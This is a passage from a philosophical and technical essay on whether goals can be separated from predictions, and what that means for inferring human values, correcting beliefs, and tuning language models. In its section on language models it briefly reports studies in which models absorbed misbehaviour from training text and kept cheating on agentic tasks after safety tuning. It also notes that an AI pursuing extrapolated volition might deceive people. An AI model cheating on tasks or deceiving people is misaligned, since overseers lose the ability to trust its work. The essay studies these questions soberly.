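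The predictive theory adds a possibility that this experiment misses. Joan may value help at 10 but hold a stubborn prediction of refusal, which stays at 80% whatever the records show.

| | Worth of help | Asks before the proof | Asks after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the odds and dislikes help | −1.25 | 12% | 12% |
| She expects refusal but accepts the proof | 10 | 12% | 99.9% |
| She stubbornly predicts refusal | 10 | 12% | 12% |

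A machine that assumes the proof has changed her mind will set her belief at 80% and conclude that help is worth −1.25 to her. It will also be very confident, because each time she doesn't ask, the evidence favours the explanation that she dislikes help over the explanation that she was pessimistic and has been corrected by nearly 1,000 to 1. If the machine hasn't considered that a prediction might persist despite evidence, more data will only make it more confident in the wrong answer.

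Kulveit's *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* describes a more extreme version of this, in which a pessimist brings about the failure he predicts. Joan's brain might predict that nobody will help her, and she would then make the prediction come true by not asking.

A Humean can accept most of this. People have false beliefs that survive good evidence, particularly when they are depressed, and Joan's could be one of them. But the Humean would deny that her prediction moves her to seek the outcome she predicts.

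It is less clear what a defender of the strong claim should say about Joan. If a desire is just a prediction that resists evidence and drives action, then she desires to go without help, and the machine inferred her goal roughly correctly. Few people would accept this description of someone who is miserable at her desk and would be grateful for ten minutes of a colleague's time. A defender could reply that she also has a stubborn prediction that her work will get finished, and that help is worth 10 to her because of it. But then the two predictions favour opposite actions, and the defender needs a reason to count one as her goal and the other as her problem. Precision can't be the reason, since the prediction of refusal is the one controlling her behaviour.

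### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

Several groups have tried to learn what people believe as well as what they want. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) estimated a reward function and the rules of the environment together. Its main aim was to reduce the amount of data needed, and its experiments assumed that the person's beliefs about those rules were correct.

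Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) dropped that assumption in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. They first watch a person perform tasks with known goals and work out which beliefs would make the person's actions sensible. They then use those beliefs to infer the person's goals in new tasks. Their algorithm could in principle learn the beliefs without being given the goals, but they found that this usually made the problem too hard.

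In one simulation, a user moved around a grid of 49 squares with mistaken beliefs about the controls, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user understood the controls, learned the wrong rewards. It learned accurate rewards when the user's beliefs were estimated first. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method.

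The estimates of the user's beliefs improved with the number of known tasks. With only one known task, a user who presses any key could believe that every key leads straight to the target. That belief can't explain why someone acts in many different ways to reach many different targets.

Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which players use thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and their actions suited a slower version of the game better than the real one. The researchers then had a computer translate each player's commands so that the real game would respond as the player seemed to expect. Players landed successfully much more often, and their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

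This is good evidence that the estimated beliefs were useful, but weaker evidence that they were correct. The assistance also slowed the spacecraft by 30% on average, which might have made the game easier whatever the players believed.

The same approach could help with Joan if a researcher paid her for correctly guessing whether colleagues will help other people who ask. If she still bets on refusal after seeing the records, the researcher can set her belief at 20% and find that help is worth 10 to her. But the method assumes that the same beliefs guide her bets and her requests. She might bet on help and still not ask, just as the drinker may confidently forecast her evening but act on a different prediction. The researcher would then set Joan's belief at 80% and again conclude that she dislikes help.

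Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate beliefs and rewards together without a set of known tasks. They point out that an action can look attractive because its reward is high or because the person is too optimistic about where it leads, and that behaviour alone doesn't separate the two. They therefore use a prior that favours accurate beliefs, with its strength set by a number called λ. A λ near zero allows almost any beliefs, while a large λ makes the estimated beliefs match what really happens.

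They tested this on 100 simulated journeys across a 25-square grid, from one corner to the opposite corner, which held all the reward. With λ at 0.001, the method put only 21% of the estimated preference on the goal square. It also inferred that the traveller believed it could move diagonally towards the goal, which the rules didn't allow. The share on the goal square rose to 43% with λ at 0.5 and was 41% with λ at 10. The researchers then used ten expert demonstrations to train each of three simulated robots, with three sets of background data for each. Their two algorithms outperformed the alternatives in six of the nine tests.

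These tests suit the method because the demonstrators had accurate beliefs. For Joan, a large λ would wrongly push her estimated belief to 80% and the estimated worth of help to −1.25. A small λ would leave the question open. Wei and colleagues leave finding suitable priors for biased people to future work.

Some research on inferring people's beliefs also assumes that those beliefs are accurate. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring a person's goal and the history of their beliefs together, then simplifies it by assuming the person knows their surroundings perfectly.

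### Copying an expert's expectations

If goals are predictions, a machine could perhaps learn them by predicting what a person will experience. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) do something close to this in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*. They train a neural network to predict an expert's next observation from the current one, then use its output as the preference distribution C. The agent gets more reward for observations that an expert would be more likely to have next, plus the usual bonus for information.

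The network was trained on 5,000 pairs of successive observations from each of three standard control problems: CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart; Acrobot, in which it swings up a two-jointed arm; and the mountain-car problem. For the mountain car, learned preferences worked much better than a fixed preference for the hilltop. The fixed preference gives the car no reason to back away from the hilltop, but an expert's next position is often further from the goal.

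The method also outperformed a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on the mountain car and CartPole. Directly copying the expert's actions did about as well on the mountain car and better on CartPole. The information bonus made little difference.

Shin and colleagues argue that their approach removes the usual ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. It gives a single answer, but only by defining a preference as whatever an expert tends to experience. Suppose Joan asks for help 12% of the time and gets it 80% of those times. She then gets help 9.6% of the time, is refused 2.4% of the time and struggles on alone the other 88%. The method would assign 88% of her preference distribution to struggling alone, whether she dislikes help or wants it badly.

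The frozen-lake agent that learned to like holes formed its preferences in much the same way. Learning from experts avoids this because experts mostly succeed. The method is therefore a sensible way to copy someone who is good at a task, but it would preserve the failures of Kulveit's pessimist as if they were goals.

### What would give a unique answer

Researchers can get a unique answer by adding assumptions or data. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. Others assume the rewards instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which the researchers assumed that servers want only to win the game. With this assumption and some restrictions on what servers could believe, they inferred how servers thought each direction of serve would affect their chances.

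*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent pursues its goals competently, an observer who knows those goals can recover the rules of its environment from its behaviour, though recovering them fully requires seeing the agent pursue many different goals. The recovered rules describe the environment itself more than the agent's beliefs about it. Recovering those beliefs requires further assumptions about the agent's consistency.

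Another approach is to fix the reward for one action in each situation. Joan's case did this by giving struggling alone a value of 0, and it also gave a refusal a value of −5. The inferred value of help depends heavily on the second number. Suppose Joan knows the odds. If a refusal is worth −10 to her, help must be worth 0 to explain her behaviour. If a refusal is worth −15, help must be worth 1.25, so she likes it after all. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption of this kind can give the wrong rewards even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

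An observer can replace some of these assumptions by watching the same person in a different environment. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the person's rewards up to a constant, if the observer knows what the person believes about both. Suppose Joan works with a second colleague who helps only half the time. If she dislikes help and a refusal lowers her reward by 5, she will ask this colleague about 4% of the time. If she is indifferent to help and a refusal lowers her reward by 10, she will ask less than 1% of the time.

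But if Joan stubbornly predicts refusal from everyone, she will ask each colleague 12% of the time. A machine that assumes she knows the odds can fit this behaviour perfectly by inferring that help and refusal are equally bad for her, at −2 each. It will wrongly conclude that she dislikes asking. So although the second environment removes one ambiguity, it also leads the machine to a new wrong answer.

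Sometimes a machine doesn't need a unique answer. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the data. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similar approach to world models, looking for guarantees about how an agent will act in new conditions when its behaviour only partly reveals its world model. All the explanations of Joan's behaviour imply that she will go on asking 12% of the time if nothing changes, but they differ on whether she would welcome help, which an assistant most needs to know.

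The machine could find out by having a colleague offer Joan help before she asks. If help is worth −1.25 to her, she should accept about 22% of the time, and if it is worth 10, she should nearly always accept. This works even if she stubbornly predicts that people will refuse her requests, because she isn't making one.

It may not work for Kulveit's pessimist. If Joan's brain predicts that she will go without help, and she acts to make this true, she may turn down the offer as well. Her choices could then match, in every test, those of someone who dislikes help. The machine would need other evidence, such as what she says she wants or how relieved she looks when a colleague steps in anyway. It would also need to assume that her relief is a better guide to her goals than her refusals, and no record of her choices could justify that assumption.

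## Can an assistant correct a person's beliefs and keep their goals?

Joan doesn't know that help is available, so a good colleague who does know can serve her goals better than she does. An AI assistant could do the same only if it could set aside what Joan believes and keep what she wants. Value learning depends on separating the two, and the strong claim gives a reason to doubt that this is possible.

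### What people would want if they knew more

In Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an early proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at, Fred wants a diamond that lies in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky thinks there is a sense in which Fred wants box B, and he calls this Fred's volition. In the terms of decision theory, a helper keeps Fred's utilities and replaces his probabilities:

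helper's score for an act = Σ P_helper(o, given the act) × U_Fred(o)

Suppose the diamond is worth 10 to Fred, an empty box is worth 0, and he is 80% sure the diamond is in box A. He scores box A at 8 and box B at 2. A helper who knows the diamond is in box B scores them at 0 and 10.

Yudkowsky proposes that the AI do this for everyone by acting on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we want to be, wherever those wishes agree. In his later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he asks what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew.

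Some philosophers define a person's good in much the same way. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings and never reasons badly about how to get what he wants. What is good for Lonnie is roughly what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to seek, which is clear fluids. (What Lonnie-Plus wants for himself could be quite different. He has no use for more information, for instance.)

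Critics mostly object to the more ambitious parts of these proposals. *Positive Alignment* (2026), for example, does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. But an assistant needs to correct beliefs even for routine requests. Suppose a programmer sees an error message about a missing package and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment, so reinstalling it won't fix the error.

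*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 47% of users' instructions in real coding conversations were incomplete or wrong for the task. The agents noticed and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. The researchers then built a benchmark of 390 requests that rest on false beliefs. Models usually gave better solutions when the prompt told them to work out the user's belief first, and GPT-5.6-Sol gained 13 points on average. In the package example, at least, the goal is easy to keep fixed, because people reinstall a package only to achieve something else.

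### When the goal is the false prediction

In Clark's version of the strong claim, Lonnie's wish to feel well is a false prediction that he already feels well. An assistant that corrected all of his false predictions would correct this one too, and he would have no reason left to drink anything.

Lonnie-Plus has full information, so he makes no false predictions and has no errors to act on. If someone asked him what Lonnie should seek, he could only predict that Lonnie is about to drink the milk.

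A defender can reply that many goals are predictions that come true because the person acts on them. "I will be well tomorrow" is accurate if it gets Lonnie to drink water, but so is "I will still be ill tomorrow" if it leads him to drink milk. When two predictions would each make themselves true, an assistant can't use accuracy to choose between them. A goal that the person won't quite reach would also be an inaccurate prediction, so a runner who is going to miss her target time by a few seconds would have to give it up, even if aiming at it made her faster.

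The defender could instead exempt goals from correction, but then the assistant needs a way to recognise goals. An assistant should probably try to relieve a man's terror of house spiders, leave alone a widower's longing for his wife to come home, and correct Joan's stubborn expectation that her colleagues will refuse.

### Does it resist evidence?

Gordon Worley, an AI alignment researcher, proposed grounding human values in prediction error. On his theory, the brain is a hierarchy of control systems that work like thermostats. Each one compares its input with a set point, and things feel good when the error is small and bad when it is large. Evolution fixed many of the set points, so experience can't easily change them. Worley hoped researchers could eventually measure these errors in the brain, which would require much less guesswork than inferring values from behaviour.

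This suggests treating a prediction as a goal if evidence doesn't change it. This rule works well for a shipwrecked sailor who has had no fresh water for days. His body continues to register thirst as an error, so an assistant should find him water instead of persuading him to expect thirst.

Resistance to evidence isn't enough to make a prediction a goal. Suppose a man with a phobia has read that house spiders are harmless, but part of his brain still predicts that one will hurt him. If resistance were enough, getting hurt by spiders would be one of his goals. A defender could reply that his prediction can change, because therapists often treat phobias successfully by exposing people to what they fear. But then an assistant can't tell a fixed set point, which would be a goal, from a belief that the right kind of evidence could still change.

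The philosopher Richard Brandt had a similar test for desires, which was to confront them vividly and repeatedly with the relevant facts. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* points out that on one reading, any desire that survives this counts as rational, even if it survives through mere stubbornness.

Abram Demski doubted that Worley's set points were predictions. He noted that many animals get far less sex than their set point, because evolution selected the set point for its effect on reproduction rather than its accuracy. He asked how minimising the distance from a set point differs from pursuing any other goal.

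He also doubted that fixing a prediction would produce a goal. Suppose one part of a predictive network always outputs "well fed". The parts that use this output will learn to ignore it because it carries no information, and the parts that predict it will easily learn to do so. Neither change makes the system look for food. Looking for food requires some part of the system to choose actions because they will reduce the fixed part's error later. That part would be a reinforcement learner, with the error as its negative reward.

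Worley answered that the fixed parts could keep their influence because of their position in the network. Jan Kulveit suggested that older systems, such as the one for hunger, insert error signals into any plan that would harm them. Either arrangement could work, but the wiring that lets some errors control plans would then function as desire. Worley said he was happy to talk about set points instead of predictions.

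### Where does the brain store it?

If the weak claim is true, an assistant could tell Joan's beliefs from her goals by looking at where her brain keeps each prediction. Her estimate of a 20% chance of getting help would be in her world model, so the assistant could use 80% in its own calculations and leave her preference distribution, C, alone. This would work even if Joan couldn't correct the estimate herself.

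But C can contain old mistakes. Suppose the man with the phobia grew up believing that house spiders were venomous, and his brain stored a low preference for rooms with spiders in them because that was quicker than working out the danger each time he saw one. Learning the truth later corrected his world model but left the stored preference unchanged. An assistant that protected everything in C would help him avoid spiders for the rest of his life.

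Finding the two stores is also hard. *More Than Irrational* (2025) tracks the beliefs of a user with a fading memory, who acts as well as possible on what they remember. The method can estimate how quickly the memory fades, but it was tested on a simple maze and starts with a correct model of the environment, which is much more information than an assistant for Joan would have.

### What happens when the prediction is wrong?

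The assistant could also use direction of fit, counting a prediction as a goal if the person responds to a mismatch by acting. This works for Ruth and her umbrella, but it would wrongly count Joan's stubborn prediction of refusal as a goal. It could also fail for the widower, who knows his wife is dead and that nothing he does will bring her back, so his longing may not lead to any action. The assistant would then miss the longing or treat it as a leftover error, when it may be part of how he loves her.

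Demski improves this test by looking at how people plan. People who predict an outcome plan on the assumption that it will happen, while people who want it watch for ways it might not happen and try to prevent them. Joan takes refusal for granted, so she keeps her evenings free to finish her work alone, and the widower buys food for one. Ruth packs spare socks because she wants dry feet and isn't sure she will have them.

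This gets all three of them right, but it has trouble with people who are confident of getting what they want. Suppose a man opens a restaurant, sure that it will succeed, and makes no plans for failure. Because he plans only for success, his confidence looks like a mere forecast, and an assistant might correct it by showing him how many new restaurants close. If he has a separate desire to succeed, he may respond by choosing a cheaper lease. But if the strong claim is true, his prediction of success was also his desire for it, and the assistant may have removed his motivation to work.

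### Would the person stand by it?

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if he hated Steve less, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. On this approach, a person's goals are the ones they would endorse on reflection.

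I think this is the best of the four tests.

 

The man with the phobia would gladly lose his fear, and Joan would be relieved to learn she was wrong about her colleagues, but the widower would probably refuse an offer to stop missing his wife.

Endorsement can also depend on false beliefs. A young man whose family taught him that attraction to men is a sickness may sincerely disown his desires, but he might accept them if he learned that this was false. So the assistant has to correct his beliefs before it can rely on what he endorses. But if goals are predictions, it has to know which of his predictions are goals before it corrects any, and it was relying on his endorsement to find out. On the strong claim, his endorsement is itself a prediction about what sort of person he is, and it could be as mistaken as any other.

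An assistant could reduce this problem by proceeding in small steps. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain someone's extrapolated volition to them as they are now. He thinks a helpful friend should go no further than the person would readily agree to, but he doesn't think this limit suits a superintelligence. Railton similarly suggests that we could reach Lonnie-Plus through a series of limited changes in belief, as long as their order makes no difference, which he admits is a big "if". The order could matter a great deal to the young man. If the assistant asks what he endorses before it corrects his belief, it may help him suppress a desire he would have accepted after the correction.

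The conversation could also change what he wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so an AI that only satisfies expressed preferences might get people's agreement by shaping what they want. If the young man endorses something after months of talking to an assistant, his endorsement may reflect the assistant's influence more than his own preferences.

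### Beliefs people want to keep

All of this assumes that people would be glad to have their false beliefs corrected. In *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, David Hyland and Mahault Albarracin extend the preference distribution C to cover a person's own beliefs. When evidence arrives, their agent picks the new belief with the highest score:

score = how good the belief feels + α × fit with the evidence − λ × distance from the old belief

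The numbers α and λ set how much the agent cares about accuracy and how strongly it resists changing its mind. If both are 1 and no belief feels better than another, the agent follows Bayes' rule.

Suppose Ruth is 80% sure that her brother didn't take money from their mother's account. She then sees a bank statement that is nine times as likely if he took the money as if he didn't. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in his innocence should fall to 31%. But if being certain of his innocence feels one unit better than being certain of his guilt, and α and λ are both 1, it falls only to 55%.

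Hyland and Albarracin recommend presenting unwelcome evidence in small steps, because large changes of mind are difficult. Under their formula, this could backfire, because the good feeling is added at every update and multiplies the odds of innocence by e (about 2.7) each time. If Ruth gets the same evidence in three equal parts, she ends up 90% sure that her brother is innocent, which is more than before she saw any of it. They tested the model only in simulations, so we don't know whether people behave like this. But I would still be wary of an assistant that tried to break bad news to Ruth gradually.

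It might do more good to make changing her mind less risky. Hyland and Albarracin cite research in which American partisans greatly overestimated the backlash they would face from their own side for dissenting. Reminding people of their past loyalty to the group made them worry less about the backlash.

*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) provides some evidence from an experiment with people. Participants saw a coloured ball and estimated the chance that it came from urn X, without knowing which of two sets of urns the computer was using. Each set gave a different explanation of the ball's colour. In some rounds, participants earned more money if the urn was X, whatever they had guessed. This raised their reported belief in X by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The rise was 0.5 points among those who weighed both explanations and 8.4 points among the roughly 17% who adopted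 whichever explanation fitted best.

So a small financial stake has little effect on most people's beliefs. Ruth has much more at stake, and her brother will presumably offer his own explanation. An assistant might help by telling her how likely each explanation is, so that she doesn't simply pick one, though Qiao didn't test this.

If the assistant used its own facts and Ruth's utilities, it might decide not to tell her she is mistaken, because it would count her comfort in believing her brother as a benefit. But she probably also cares about her mother's money, which she can't protect while she is mistaken. *MindHelper* (2026) describes a robot that corrects people only when a false belief gets in the way of what they are doing. When David is wrong about where the apple is, the robot says nothing until he fails to find it, and then fetches it from the fridge. This rule is sensible when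 waiting does little harm, as with the apple, but Ruth's mother's account may be empty by the time Ruth's belief visibly gets in her way.

*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations, would make honesty a fixed constraint. It notes that an AI following extrapolated volition would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deceptions. This constraint would stop Ruth's assistant from lying to her, but the assistant would still have to decide when to raise a subject she hasn't asked about.

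### Goals that depend on a mistaken picture of the world

Correcting a belief can also remove the concept a person uses to state a goal. Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone, but there are no such beings. John Wentworth calls the general difficulty the pointers problem. People care about things as they appear in their own models of the world, and a machine has to work out what, if anything, those things correspond to in its model. AI researchers call it an ontological crisis when an agent replaces its world model with one that lacks the concepts its goals depend on.

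Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger even after he learned that celestial beings are a myth. A Humean can easily explain this by saying that Fred wanted to stop hating people and thought becoming a celestial being would achieve that. The explanation is less helpful if Fred also wanted to be made of pure energy for its own sake, since nothing in the world as he now understands it matches that wish.

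The weak claim leaves this problem roughly where it was, with one extra complication. Suppose Lonnie's C gives 0.8 to being well and 0.2 to being ill. A doctor then teaches him to distinguish two ways of being well, which he likes equally. If he had a utility function, each of them could simply take over the old utility of being well. But the probabilities in C have to add up to one, so there are two ways to update it:

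| | Well, first way | Well, second way | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the old 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Keep each way four times as probable as illness | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

If Lonnie chooses plans by the average of ln C, the second row preserves his choices, while the first halves the strength of his preference for being well. If he minimises risk, and the two ways of being well are always equally likely, the first row preserves his choices. An assistant that taught him the new distinction would need to know how he chooses plans before it could carry his goals over correctly.

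The strong claim makes the problem worse. If Fred's goal just is the prediction that he will become a celestial being, then correcting the myth removes the goal, and he has no separate wish for the assistant to translate. Clark's idea that a desire is a web of beliefs helps a little, because part of the web can survive the correction. Fred might stop expecting to turn into energy and still expect to become kinder.

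But suppose the myth had also led Fred to expect that he would live for ever. An assistant that corrected his belief in the myth would have to decide whether to help him become kinder, live longer or both. A Humean would ask which of these Fred cared about. On the strong claim, the assistant could only ask which prediction was more precise, and the difference in precision might just reflect which part of the story his elders repeated most often.

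## Would an AI trained to predict people take on their goals?

An assistant that already shared people's goals would have less need to extract them from their predictions. Ratoff (2021), in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?*, argues that an AI with a predictive mind would come to share our moral motivations, such as valuing humanity for its own sake and avoiding harm. The argument goes roughly like this:

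1. Any future AI with general intelligence will have a predictive mind, perhaps because its builders choose that design, because it is the easiest to build, or because no other design can produce general intelligence.
2. An agent with a predictive mind acts as it expects to act.
3. It learns what to expect from human conduct, which is mostly decent and includes no example of anyone taking over the world.
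4. It therefore comes to expect decent conduct of itself, and behaves decently whatever motivations it started with.

Ratoff worries that bad actors would ignore any policy of building only AI that shares our values. If the fourth step is right, this problem matters much less, because even an AI built by bad actors would pick up human restraint.

The fourth step depends on the strong claim. If the AI kept its goals in a separate preference distribution, watching people would improve its forecasts without changing its goals. The step is doubtful even if the strong claim is true. An AI that began by firmly predicting its own conquests would keep predicting them however many decent people it observed. If evidence could easily change its goals, it could also lose decent ones, for instance after a year among fraudsters.

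### Imitation and other targets

An agent that learns only to act as people do is an imitator. It learns by maximising the probability that its model assigns to a record of human behaviour. It would probably be fairly safe, because very few people do anything catastrophic, but it would copy ordinary faults. If people lie in 2% of their answers, a faithful imitator that gives a million answers a day will tell about 20,000 lies a day.

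But a predictive architecture doesn't have to imitate anyone. It reduces errors, and its designer decides what counts as an error. If the agent compares its own behaviour with what a person would have done, it will imitate people. If it compares the state of the world with a target the designer picked, it will pursue that target, just as a thermostat can heat a room to 20 degrees or to 40. A bad actor could therefore build a predictive AI with a bad target, which Ratoff hoped the architecture would guard against.

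Designers with good intentions would also want to set targets. Billions of people can already act like an average person, and the main reason to build a very intelligent machine is to do things they can't.

### What happened with language models

Language models offer a partial test of these arguments. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalist Reward Models* that this is a form of imitation learning.

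During training, the model differs from Ratoff's agents in that it can reduce its errors only by changing its predictions, because the training text is fixed. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* contrasts active inference, which treats perception and action symmetrically, with a popular view of language models as simulators that don't act on the world. The model begins to act when someone uses it to write. It draws a token at random from its predicted probabilities and adds it to the text. If it gives a word a probability of 80%, it writes that word 80% of the time, so its predictions become behaviour without having to resist any evidence.

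Some evidence suggests that models come to behave like the characters they read about. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later tuning weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

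This is good evidence for Ratoff's idea that a predictor acts as it expects something like itself to act. But it counts against the third step, because the models also took their expectations from what people write about AI, and a lot of fiction is about machines that turn on their makers. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) relays a warning from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that the problem may get far worse once models class themselves as superhuman AI, because they seem to learn much more negative expectations about such systems. It also describes an experiment in which standard tuning made a model behave safely in chats, but the model kept misbehaving in tasks where it acted as an agent. The misbehaviour disappeared when researchers used additional documents to break the model's association between cheating on tasks and being bad.

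The objection that an imitator would be of little use was partly right. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that prediction alone gives large models broad knowledge and some ability to reason, which is more than an average person could offer on many subjects. But they also explain why developers want more than imitation. If half the population believes a myth, a model should know about the myth without repeating it in half its answers. A coding assistant should recognise common mistakes but write code like the best programmers in its training data.

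Developers therefore gave their predictors targets, as the objection implied they would. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes reinforcement learning after the first stage of training as widely adopted at scale, and credits it with large improvements in long reasoning, adapting to new environments and following human values.

### How tuning mixes a prediction with a goal

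In this later stage, a reward function scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why reward can't be the only aim. A model that did nothing but maximise reward would end up producing the single highest-scoring text every time, even if the reward function captured human preferences perfectly. Developers usually prevent this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model:

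score = average reward − β × divergence from the original model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which active inference uses to measure risk, and β sets how much it counts. The model with the highest possible score is

tuned P(answer) = original P(answer) × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward in place of evidence.

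Suppose a model is equally likely to answer A or B to some question. Let β be 1, and let the reward be 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) for A and 0 for B. Tuning multiplies the odds of A by 4, so 50/50 becomes 80/20, which scores 0.92. Leaving the model at 50/50 would score 0.69, and so would always answering A, because the penalty would cancel the extra reward. With β at one half, the best mixture would be 94/6.

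*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents, replacing answers with whole sequences of steps. But *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that the result describes tuning that has fully converged. The result only suggests what happens in practice, where developers may stop training once the model has moved a certain distance.

After tuning, a single distribution represents both the prediction and the goal. The model's 80% for A depends on how common A was in human text and on how strongly the reward favoured it, but the number doesn't show how much is due to each. This may be the closest thing in engineering to the strong claim. Korbak and colleagues compare their account to active inference, since both treat an agent as a generative model that moves towards a distribution representing desired behaviour. But the reward came from outside the model, not from predicting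 text.

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward in terms of the two models:

reward = β × ln(tuned P ÷ original P) + β × ln Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Direct preference optimisation uses this to avoid training a separate reward model. Relative to the original model, it directly raises the probability of the answer people chose by more than that of the answer they rejected. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as the standard method at writing summaries and single replies in a dialogue.

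### Why the original model matters

The rearranged formula contains the original model, so we can't calculate the reward from the tuned model alone. Here is what an 80/20 split implies about the reward if β is 1:

| A/B before tuning | A/B after tuning | Reward for A minus reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 80/20 | 1.39 |
| 80/20 | 80/20 | 0 |
| 95/5 | 80/20 | −1.56 |

All three tuned models behave identically. Training made A more likely in the first case, left its likelihood unchanged in the second, and made it less likely in the third, where A is still the more common answer only because it was so common before training.

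A goal can even be almost invisible in behaviour. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to prefer valid Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The ratio of the tuned model's probability to the original's was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of new test pairs, yet the tuned model never produced a valid route itself. If tuning raises an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, the implied reward is large (6.9 with β at 1), but the model will still almost never give that answer.

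Even with the original model, the recovered reward may not be the right one. Razin and colleagues found that rewards calculated this way depend heavily on the exact tokens used, so they often rank paraphrased or translated answers less accurately than a separate reward model does.

The choice of baseline can also create a reward that nobody used. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) note that, under mild conditions, any model can be treated as a tuned version of any other. They took Google's Gemma as the original and Meta's Llama as the tuned version, and calculated which one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" the imaginary tuning would have rewarded. (They gave more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to use, because otherwise junk tokens dominated the results.) "Freedom" came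 top and "Love" came close to the bottom. With Llama as the original, the order would be reversed. Nobody tuned Gemma into Llama, so this reward describes a difference between the two models, and neither model necessarily has it as a goal.

Christian and colleagues also found traces of the original predictions in separate reward models, which developers usually build from language models. One developer had trained two reward models on the same human preferences, one based on Gemma and one on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". So even a reward model, which is supposed to contain only people's preferences, reflects what its underlying language model had learned to predict.

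### Getting the reward back out

Several groups have tried to recover the reward from a tuned model, mostly by comparing its answers with answers from before the tuning. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues tuned two small models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to write less toxic text. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to look for a reward that scored the new answers higher than the old ones. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 88.5% accuracy.

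They also used the recovered rewards to tune the original models again. In one test, this cut the smaller model's share of toxic outputs from 12.4% to about 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the real reward. However, eight different recovered rewards classified sentences about equally well, even though some mainly penalised toxic sentences and others mainly favoured harmless ones.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) deals with this ambiguity by using the Bayesian version of the method and narrowing the range of likely rewards over five rounds of data. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters. For helpfulness, which is harder to define than toxicity, the recovered reward was higher for the tuned model's answer than for the original model's 73% of the time.

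Their most useful result shows what can go wrong when someone acts on a poorly identified reward. A model tuned on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off abruptly. Tuning on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as tuning on the real one, without these problems. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check their answer because they had the original model and a reward they had chosen themselves, and an observer of Joan has neither.

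A related approach is to ask a language model to name the objectives behind another model's training. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) does this with a prompt that shows how the other model's responses changed from one training stage to the next, so it also relies on earlier versions of that model.

Li and colleagues calculate a reward from a single model, without an earlier version. They can do this because they prove that next-token prediction already solves a form of inverse reinforcement learning. For a complete answer, the reward is the logarithm of the answer's probability (times a constant), plus a term that depends only on the question. In effect, the baseline is a model that gives every answer the same probability. This method would give A a reward 1.39 higher than B in all three rows of the table.

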